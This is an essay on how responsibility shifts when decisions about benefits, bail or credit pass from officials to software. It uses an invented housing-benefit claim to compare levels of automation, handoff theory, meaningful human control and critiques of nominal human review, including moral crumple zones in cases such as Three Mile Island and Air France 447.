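# Human-to-machine handoffs in automated decisions, and how responsibility is lost in them

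## How a decision passes from a person to a machine

An automated decision is a decision about a person or case in which software wholly or mainly produces the outcome. Public agencies and companies now make such decisions about benefits, bail, job applications, credit and medical cover. They tend to move to software in steps. An agency automates one task, such as looking up an applicant's income, and later another. It often keeps a member of staff, the reviewer, to check or sign the result. Each transfer of a task from a person to a machine, or back again, is a handoff.

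A reviewer's signature makes a decision look like a person's. Whether a person made it depends on what the software had already done when the reviewer saw the case and what the reviewer could still change. The same details bear on who should answer for it if a wrong decision does harm.

### One claim, four arrangements

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for describing how tasks are divided between people and machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

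A ten-level scale describes how much a computer does in selecting a decision. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lists all the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 up, it acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person is told afterwards, which at level 10 is nothing.

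An invented case shows what the scale measures. A woman claims a housing benefit open to anyone who earns less than €1,400 a month. She earns €1,150 a month, so she qualifies in both February and March. But her employer paid February's wages late, so the tax record shows nothing for February and €2,300 for March.

In the first arrangement, an official does everything. She notices the odd pair of figures, asks for payslips, sees that the March payment covers two months' work, grants the claim and orders the payment. If she has a computer, she uses it only for typing.

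The agency then buys software that pulls each claimant's tax record and scores the risk of overpayment from 0 to 100. This claimant scores 81. The official still decides and may ask for payslips, but she now starts from the 81 and a line showing March income of €2,300. She also has more files than before, because the agency bought the software to save time.

In the third arrangement, the software applies the income limit itself, drafts a refusal for March and puts it in a queue for the official to approve or stop. The file holds no payslips because the software does not use them.

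In the fourth there is no queue. The software refuses the claim and sends the letter, and an official looks at the case only if the claimant appeals. To appeal, the claimant has to know that she can and work out that the late wages caused the refusal.

| Arrangement | Gathers facts | Weighs them | Chooses | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official decides | Official | Official | Official (level 1) | Official |
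| Software scores, official decides | Software; official may add | Software, then official | Official (level 1, or 4 if the score comes with a recommendation) | Official |
| Software decides, official approves | Software | Software | Software, subject to approval (level 5) | Software, once the official approves |
| Software decides, official sees appeals | Software | Software | Software (level 7 or higher) | Software |

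The claim starts to go wrong in the first column of the second row, where the tax record replaces the payslip. Nobody has automated a decision yet, and an organisation chart would still show the official deciding as before, but the fact that would have changed her mind is now harder to find. Parasuraman and his co-authors make the related point that automation changes the work of the people who remain and does not merely take some of it away. Approving drafts is a different job from investigating claims, even if the same official does both.

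### In the loop, on it and over it

Lawyers and policy writers more often sort these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the path from input to output. A person in the loop must approve each decision. A person on the loop watches and may step in. A person over the loop, or "in command", decides how the system works in general but does not handle individual cases.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the spatial picture hides a difference in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the engineers' scale. At level 5 there is no decision until a person approves it, whereas at level 6 the process runs unless a person vetoes it. On the ten-level scale this change is a single step, the same size as any other. Suppose the official in the third arrangement is off sick for a week with 400 draft refusals in her queue. If the software needs her approval, 400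 people wait, but if it gives her 48 hours to object, all 400 refusals go out.

Baum and Laux argue that gates are not necessarily safer. Someone who must approve every case, and clicks "approve" without judging any of them, is in the loop but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared watcher with real power to intervene may protect people better. The first case is nominal review, in which a person formally approves the output but lacks the time, information, authority or will to change it. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. An official with an hour and a full set of payslips may still defer to the score of 81 because of automation bias, while one who distrusts the score entirely may have only forty seconds per file, too little time for more than nominal review.

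The position over the loop deserves more attention than it gets. Baum and Laux call this control anticipatory, meaning that someone sets limits before the system runs, observes how it behaves, and then revises the limits. If nobody can revisit the choice, they count it as ordinary design. In the benefits agency, the manager who sets the income rule holds this position. If she had the software average earnings over two months, she would correct this claim and every other one like it, which the approving official cannot do from her queue.

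Baum and Laux distinguish watchers who can stop a decision before it takes effect from periodic reviewers who can only change how the system treats later cases. The appeals official in the fourth arrangement fits neither group neatly, because an appeals official reverses individual decisions, but only after they have taken effect and only for people who complain.

### Why "the same" function is not the same

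People usually think of automation as a machine doing the same job a person used to do. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, likewise defines it as a device independently performing a function that a human used to perform.

Deirdre Mulligan, a scholar of law and technology at Berkeley, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the idea of handoff. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they argue that replacing one part of a system with another does not leave its ethics and politics unchanged, even when the parts are modular and the system still does its job. In *Handoffs with Integrity*, an early set of slides on the theme, Mulligan (2016) used elections to raise the problem, asking what "recount" means and what properties a system must have to support one. A machine that tallies votes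 without keeping a paper record performs the function of counting but leaves nothing to recount.

Their method compares what a system does, what its parts are, where they connect and how they act on one another before and after a change, and asks what set off the change. The benefits agency's function seems constant, since it decides claims throughout. Its parts, connections and interactions change as a tax database and a software supplier replace payslips and telephone calls. The trigger may have been a backlog. Someone also had to define "income" for the software as the total in the tax record for a calendar month. Officials used to interpret that word case by case, and a claimant could argue with them about it. Now an analyst has interpreted it once for everybody, quite possibly without thinking of it as a decision about anyone. This gives power over the claim to someone the claimant will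 never meet and whose name is not on the letter.

Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens*, traced such a shift at the US Census Bureau, which must by law keep people's answers confidential. The Bureau's experts used to do this by swapping individual records and suppressing tables, after debating which ones. For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a method in which a program adds random noise to the published figures. A parameter called epsilon measures the loss of privacy, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy but less accurate counts. The function was ostensibly unchanged, but a few abstract judgments, such as how large epsilon should be and how to divide it across the data, replaced a great many particular ones. Responsibility for the design passed from statisticians to computer scientists. The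 Bureau also stopped publishing unaltered population counts for census blocks, its smallest areas, and demographers and political advocates found that their knowledge no longer equipped them to engage with the method.

Secrecy does not explain this, because the new technique allowed the Bureau to publish the details of its protection system for the first time, and the Bureau invited outsiders to take part. It still did not gain the trust it hoped for. Abdu and colleagues studied only this one case, using public documents, and the Bureau mostly exchanged one statistical technique for another, which is some way from a machine replacing an official. Still, the benefits agency's definition of "income" and the Bureau's epsilon are both settings that replaced many small judgments by the organisation's own staff.

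Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) applied the idea to cars in *Through the Handoff Lens*. They argued that fully driverless cars, driver-assistance systems and connected cars all do the driving in some sense, but that each has its own consequences for the passenger's privacy, autonomy and responsibility. Sim and Choo (2026) applied the idea to health care in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, drawing on studies of peer support and of advance care planning, in which patients settle their wishes for future treatment. Participants worried less about technical accuracy than about matters such as whether AI would represent their decisions properly or blur who was accountable.

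### Outcomes that are settled before the approval

Some of the power that moves in a handoff goes into features that hardly look like decisions.

Ranking is one way a decision passes from a person to a machine. Suppose 600 claims arrive each week and officials can read only 100. The software sorts them by risk score, lowest first, because low-risk claims are quick to pay. A claim with a score of 81 sits near the bottom, so no official reads it that week. The claimant's rent is due, and the claim goes unpaid even though nobody has refused it.

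Filtering can hide whole claims from an official, or evidence within a claim. If the software refuses every claim that scores above 80 and passes the rest to an official, the official may examine each file carefully and still have no influence on this claim. The official in the third arrangement sees an income total but no payslip, so she honestly and carefully concludes from the evidence she has that the claimant earned too much.

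Defaults influence decisions by making one choice easier than the others. For example, a form may open with "refuse" already selected, so that an official can confirm the refusal with one click but needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature to change it. The official is free to choose either, but with a few hundred files to get through, the difference in effort will decide many of them.

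The ten-level scale captures little of this. It places a shortlist at level 3, near the human end, because a person makes the final choice, even though whoever built the shortlist has already rejected every other option.

### What the person can still change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a more exact way to determine how much of a decision is left to the person. They borrow it from computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute. An "oracle machine" is a program that pauses at marked points to send a question to an outside source and receive an answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the human as that source and count the "real" queries. A query is real if the answer can send the program down different paths that do not all have the same set of possible outputs. A query that only lets the person halt the program with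 no output does not count as real.

Write *x* for the case and *f* for the person's answers. Three arrangements then come apart:

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The software computes an outcome from *x* alone, and the person can let it through or stop it.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end. The software turns *x* into a question *q*(*x*), and the person's answer, *f*(*q*(*x*)), is the outcome. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
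- In involved interaction there are several, with no fixed limit, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner. It can show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the start to decide where and when to travel.

In the benefit claim, an official who can only approve or stop a draft refusal is a trivial monitor. Stopping the refusal does little for the claimant, because it does not get the claim paid. An official who receives a score and then chooses is at the endpoint. None of the four arrangements contains an involved interaction. In such an interaction, the software would show the official the empty February and the double March, ask whether the payment covered two months, recalculate, and then follow up on anything the answer raised.

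The two classifications disagree about the official who must approve a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux place her in the loop because nothing happens without her sign-off, while Chiodo and colleagues class her with people on the loop because nothing she does shapes the result. Each is partly right, and a rule that only requires "a human in the loop" does not specify which meaning applies. Whether the official can shape the result matters more to the claimant, who needs a different outcome and will not get one from an official who can only withhold approval.

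Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics has limits as a description of people. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ options (just over a million), even though a person could answer the questions but not read the list. It is also hard to tell which type a real system belongs to, because software that asks many questions might ignore the answers. To rule out a simpler process than the questions suggest, an inspector has to analyse the whole computation rather than a few examples.

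Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, but they find that it can make responsibility harder to assign. Each real query reveals a little of what the software is doing, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones and the decision is easier to explain. As the chain grows, however, it becomes harder to tell which answer or calculation led to the harm. A single approval at the end shows clearly what the person contributed, but not how the software reached its result. They say this trade-off between technical explainability and the attribution of legal responsibility is unavoidable.

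That seems too strong. The argument is conceptual, and an investigator with a full log could rerun a deterministic program with one answer changed and see whether the outcome changed. This would settle simple cases, but not those in which several answers mattered only in combination, or in which a different answer would have led the software to questions the official was never asked. A single approval makes it easy to find the person who clicked, but Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn courts against making a scapegoat of that person.

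### What "responsible" can mean

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the outcome. The employer who paid late and the tax database are both causes of the refusal. Moral responsibility means being open to praise or blame, which no one would assign to a database. Legal liability is a consequence that the law attaches to an outcome, such as a penalty or a duty to compensate. An agency can be liable even if all its staff behaved well. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to a person or body that can impose consequences, such as a tribunal or a legislature.

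Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary and the two together as sufficient. On a standard reading, which the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* offers as a partial answer, a person had control if she could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition requires that her state of mind was one for which she can properly answer for the act and its consequences. The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records that some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control, and that a few deny there is a distinct knowledge condition.

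The distinction is useful here because handoffs separate knowledge from control. In the first arrangement the official has both, since she has read the payslips and can grant the claim. In the third she has a little control, because she can stop the draft, but she does not know about the late wages and nothing on her screen would prompt her to ask. The analyst who defined "income" had a great deal of control but has never heard of the claimant. It is harder to judge whether he should have foreseen that some employers pay late than whether an official should have read a payslip in her hand. The manager and the supplier each have some further share of the knowledge or control. This is the problem of many hands, in which responsibility for an outcome becomes hard to locate because many people contributed to it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) recounts that Nissenbaum put this problem first among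 four barriers to accountability in computing.

An agency can assign accountability without first answering that question. It can name in advance the person who must explain every refusal to a tribunal, whether or not that person controlled or understood a particular refusal. What that person can explain still depends on the arrangement. The official in the first arrangement can describe how she read the payslips, while the official in the third can report only that the draft arrived and that she approved it.

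## The case for keeping a person in the decision

People who want a person in automated decisions usually begin by arguing that an official holding the payslips could notice the odd pair of figures, listen to the claimant's explanation and account for the result afterwards. Some go further and argue that an agency owes the claimant a human judge even if software would judge more accurately.

### What a person can do that a rule cannot

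*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) gives a medical example of a case that the rule did not account for. Software estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give the patient blood if something goes wrong, which is nearly always true. But this patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a doctor who knows this can set the estimate aside. Better statistics on the same inputs would not help, because the software has no input for the patient's beliefs, just as the benefits software had none for late wages.

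Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that making exceptions has drawbacks. Every case is unusual in some way, so a reviewer who adjusts all of them stops treating like cases alike and may add errors of her own.

The philosopher van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that the difficulty goes deeper than missing inputs. Following the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, she holds that the work of seeing another person properly never ends, because people keep changing and any fixed picture of them is wrong. She admits that people do this work badly. Non-autistic people, for instance, have long misread autistic people's gestures as meaningless. But she argues that judges can learn to see people better, and that law at its best aims at such learning. Her argument is about what courts are for, and it leaves open how well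 judges see people today.

Mercy concerns claimants whom the rule describes correctly. Suppose the woman really did earn €1,450 in March, €50 over the limit, because she worked an extra shift to pay for a funeral. She does not qualify, but an official with discretion might pay her anyway. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system depends on mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle. A summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the weaker claim that mercy is "far harder to automate", because legal rules cannot fully explain something that is by definition undeserved. If a programmer wrote "ignore €50 earned for a funeral" into the software, the claimant would have a right to the money, and paying her would no longer be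 mercy.

That reasoning works against software that applies written rules, but less clearly against software trained on thousands of past acts of leniency, which might reproduce the pattern without anyone stating a rule. To exclude trained software too, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need their further claim that mercy depends on who is judging.

Decision-makers should both give reasons and hear objections, because people need to know the reasons for a decision in order to answer them. A prisoner who learns why a board refused parole can accept the refusal or work out how to contest it. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, criticises the debate about AI judges for dwelling on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglecting the process values of explainability, answerability and reciprocity. Software can generate a letter that contains reasons,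 but it is harder to say who is responsible for them, or who would change their mind after hearing a good reply.

### Why accuracy might not settle the matter

If software decides 97 claims in 100 correctly and officials decide 94, anyone who wants a person in the decision only to catch errors should choose the software.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue for keeping human judgment even if machines are better in every measurable respect. They think it matters that whoever judges could also be judged, so they say the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour lives under the same criminal law and might one day be the defendant. In their view, this sense of "there but for the grace of God" makes the verdict a form of self-rule.

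Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in another way. Human judges may need to be vulnerable to their own rulings even if machines do not. The disagreement depends on whether shared vulnerability is valuable in itself or because it makes judges careful. If its value is in making judges careful, one could test whether well-designed software is as careful. The case for role-reversibility also fits juries better than benefits offices, since an official with a secure salary may never expect to claim housing benefit.

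Arguments from dignity divide in a similar way. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form, which holds that a human decision-maker is inherently more respectful, from a weak form, which holds that the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as supplying context or letting the claimant object. Supporters of the strong form say that software judges a person's "data shadow" and so treats her as an object. But if a human presence were enough, they would be satisfied by an official who approved refusals without reading them. They presumably also want the official to pay attention to the case, which brings them close to the weak form. Supporters of the weak form, in turn, have to allow that a machine with an excellent appeals process might protect dignity equally well.

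Huq (2020) observes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that European data protection law had embraced such a right, but no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that judges in most jurisdictions strongly believe AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. Tasioulas concedes that his process values do not rule out AI judges in every context. A defender of human decisions can accept this and argue that the claim to a human judge grows with the decision's effect on a person, so it is strong in sentencing and absent in scheduling sewer repairs.

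### Meaningful human control

Another defence is based on responsibility. In debates about autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for the principle that people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define the phrase. They too hold that being in the loop is not enough. They start from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an act if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend "way of deciding" to include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

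The **tracking condition** requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons concern. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the system must correctly detect whether any are present and change its behaviour accordingly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and not with the humidity.

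An image classifier that told wolves from huskies fails the condition. Most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it had learned to detect snow. It could sort new pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a system that arguably meets the condition, an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists or pedestrians but drives only in lanes closed to both. Instead of changing the car, the designers keep it out of situations in which it would ignore a reason that matters.

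The **tracing condition** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. A commander meets it if she knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. She has complete control and is fully guilty, so meaningful control does not make a system good. The condition fails when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. In that case, no one both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. The benefits agency has the same problem if the analyst knows that "income" means a calendar-month total but the official who signs the refusals believes it means what someone earned that month.

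Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. A designer or manager can have that control months before a case is decided, provided she understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. So this account is a much stronger argument for making someone responsible than for giving the claimant a hearing.

### Nine jobs for one person

Legislators who require a human in the loop rarely state what the human is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and one person may fill several at once.

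| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances, counter bias | Checking a facial-recognition match |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot overriding the autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | Explaining a prison sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Hearing a claimant in person |
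| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A doctor with the final say over software's advice |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | A sign-off that ticks a box |
| Friction | Slow things down | Approving each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | A professional body resisting replacement |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser entering a client's details |

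The roles place different demands on the person. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, and justifying the result honestly requires understanding how the machine reached it. Absorbing liability may require only being present. A law that does not name the role therefore allows an organisation to pick the least demanding one.

Crootof and colleagues cite MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud, as an example of the corrective role. An audit found that 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. An error rate of 44% is also very high for accusations of fraud. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding.

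Two of these roles can conflict in one official. Suppose the agency wants her to correct errors and also to be accountable, so it puts her name on every decision and demands a written report whenever she departs from the software's draft. She suspects that the €2,300 includes late wages but cannot yet prove it. If she approves the refusal, she can point to the software's draft, but if she stops it and turns out to be wrong, her name will be on a report explaining why she departed from that draft. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, note that accountability can make a reviewer more attentive but can also deter her from overriding an output when she expects to have no good explanation. The agency could reduce the conflict by requiring a reason for approvals as well.

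### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. On their definition a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
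- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- **Self-control:** she can choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone watching a fleet of driverless cars may lose this through sheer boredom.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and marks down highly ranked Black applicants has power, knowledge and self-control, and protects nobody.

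They argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The racist is therefore fully responsible but, lacking fitting intentions, wholly ineffective. An official with forty seconds per file and no payslips lacks the knowledge, so on this account she is not morally responsible for missing the late wages. If an agency denies her the means to find an error, it cannot fairly blame her for missing it.

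All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. Some are also outside an employer's control. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which reports on workshops about designing oversight jobs, recommends stimulating work and real autonomy, but accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

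Defenders of human decisions have to concede that a reviewer who lacks these four conditions gives the claimant no protection. Ben Green, a critic of oversight rules, adds that such a reviewer can make faulty software look legitimate. Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, is more sceptical still, and reads the empirical studies as consistently showing that oversight does not improve performance. Defenders can answer that many reviewers never had the four conditions, but then they have to demand review that meets them, which takes time.

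### Real review at 600 claims a week

The benefits officials have time to read 100 of their 600 weekly claims properly. If a proper reading takes half an hour, they have 50 hours a week and would need 300 to read every claim. If they divided their time evenly, they would have five minutes per claim, which is not enough to obtain a payslip. The agency could hire six times as many officials, but that would defeat the purpose of the software.

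It could instead choose which claims a person sees. Sterz and colleagues describe a technique called conformal prediction, in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The software acts alone if the set holds one answer, and a person picks among the answers if it holds several. For certain tasks this has made the joint decisions more accurate. But a guarantee of 95% still allows the set to miss the right answer in about 30 of the 600 claims. The late-wages claim could easily be among them, since €2,300 is far above €1,400 and nothing in the tax record gives reason for doubt. This method sends people the claims for which the software produces several possible answers, but the argument from the unforeseen case was about claims for which it produces only one.

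A better rule for defenders of human review is to let software grant claims and have a person decide every refusal. If 100 of the 600 drafts are refusals, the existing staff can spend half an hour on each, including a call to the claimant. The people who stand to lose then get a hearing, a chance of mercy and someone who can answer for the result. Some wrong payments will go out unchecked, and the agency will need a person again if it later demands the money back. In a week with 200 refusals, the agency would have to find more staff or pay the extra claimants provisionally, because otherwise the safeguard would harm them by making them wait unpaid.

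This works only while adverse decisions are few enough for people to examine. Where speed or scale makes that impossible, Baum and Laux suggest that control through limits set in advance may remain viable. The manager who has the software average two months' wages exercises this kind of control, and she may satisfy both tracking and tracing. A defender who cares mainly about responsibility can accept that arrangement, but one who believes that the agency owes each refused claimant a hearing must argue that it should pay for more officials or refuse fewer people.

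## The case that human review conceals who decides

An agency that is unwilling to hire more officials or refuse fewer people can take the cheaper option of keeping one official to approve the software's drafts. It can then point to her whenever someone objects to the software. Critics of human review argue that this fails to protect claimants and makes the software harder to challenge, because the agency can say that a person decides.

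### What 41 policies ask for

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, makes the fullest case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and sorted them by what they require.

Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. The benefits agency could comply by having its official click "approve" on every draft refusal. Others stress the official's discretion to depart from the draft, but an official who has never seen the payslips has no reason to use it. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

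Evidence suggests that human reviewers often cannot check automated decisions effectively. Some of it comes from experiments on automation bias, but the problem predates current software. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an organisation installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that with recent AI, reviewers lose their command of the work as machines do more of it. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65% correctly, while the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. An expert who disagrees with that model will usually be wrong, so she has good reason to defer to it. But if she does, she will also defer when she is right, and the model's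 error will go uncorrected.

The benefits official is better placed than the scientist, since she can ask for a payslip that the software has never used. Bainbridge's point applies most strongly to reviewers who have only the machine's information.

Green's second objection is that if reviewers cannot correct a faulty algorithm, a rule requiring them leaves the fault in place while giving the agency a reason to say it has dealt with the problem. Agencies can then adopt software that they would otherwise struggle to defend. For example, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin had seen a risk score from a commercial program whose workings were secret. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed such scores, partly because judges remained free to disagree with them. Austria's employment service similarly told critics of its software, which scored jobseekers' prospects and marked women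 down, that its advisers had the final word.

The same arrangement helps vendors and agencies avoid blame when something goes wrong. In another of Green's examples, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifting suspect, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. That may well be true, but it leaves out the people who chose the software and decided how detectives should use it.

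These cases show that institutions do defend software by pointing to a reviewer, but not how often they do so or whether any of the three institutions would have given up the software without that defence. Green's survey cannot answer these questions either, because it covers what the rules say and not how agencies responded to them.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named the pattern of blame that worries Green. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) defines a moral crumple zone as a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure she had limited control over, and so protects the technology's reputation. An organisation may create one deliberately or by accident.

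Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that drew heat from the reactor's cooling system. The plant shut itself down and a relief valve opened, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water level, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

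Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she points to the other people who had shaped what they could do. Designers had left out the gauge. Managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

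Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work. Control passed to the pilots, without the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the pilots pulled it up.

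The design of the aircraft then made the mistake harder to recognise. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning resumed. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed while the other pulled. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

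French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots and mentioned further down that Airbus knew this model's sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish also traces the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. Under the American rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the software has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have malfunctioned. A benefits agency would get the same result if it defined its software as working correctly whenever an official had the chance to stop a draft.

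Elish writes about public blame, however, and legal liability can differ from it. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court found the companies should have acted sooner on known risks, including sensor icing and inadequate pilot training. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reports that Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court. The ruling blamed the companies rather than the pilots, but it came 17 years after the crash, and each company was fined €225,000, the maximum the law allows.

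Elish's own counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s because a software error made it display that it had delivered no dose when it had. The press blamed the computer, and Elish suggests two reasons. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and the technicians could tell that something was wrong only from patients who felt pain. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly right after a well-publicised disaster.

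Wrongly refused benefits resemble the Therac-25 overdoses more than a plane crash, because the harm occurs one letter at a time and the official approving the drafts sees nothing unusual. Elish's cases therefore do not establish that the public will blame that official. Her account of certification applies more easily, because an agency can write the reviewer's responsibility into its procedures long before there is any press coverage.

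### Making the institution justify itself

Green would move the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision and show that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes. Those justifications would then undergo democratic public review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they were approved.

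The benefits agency would have to run a trial to meet the requirement for evidence, because describing its official's training would not be enough. Suppose it gives officials 200 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, 20 of which the software gets wrong, and allows five minutes for each claim. If they catch four of the 20 errors, the agency can no longer present their review as the safeguard. It might give them more time and test again, correct the software's definition of income, or drop the project. The public stage would also let claimants' advocates ask why the software counts income by calendar month, before anyone has lost a benefit because of it.

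This reverses the burden of proof. Under most of the policies Green surveyed, an agency may assume that its human review works until somebody shows that it doesn't. The person best placed to show this is a claimant who was refused, but that claimant knows little about the software.

### How far officials have come round

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, now accepts most of this argument. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve common assumptions about oversight and explains why each can be wrong. They include the beliefs that operators have the authority to decide, that they know when to intervene, and that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it. In Poland, for example, advisers at public employment offices could formally override software that sorted jobseekers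 into three categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the system makes the decisions and to build its safeguards accordingly. The benefits agency could not then call its score of 81 mere advice if officials nearly always followed it. EDPS also cites Elish and warns against using operators as scapegoats. After a failure, it wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could handle, rather than why the person missed one.

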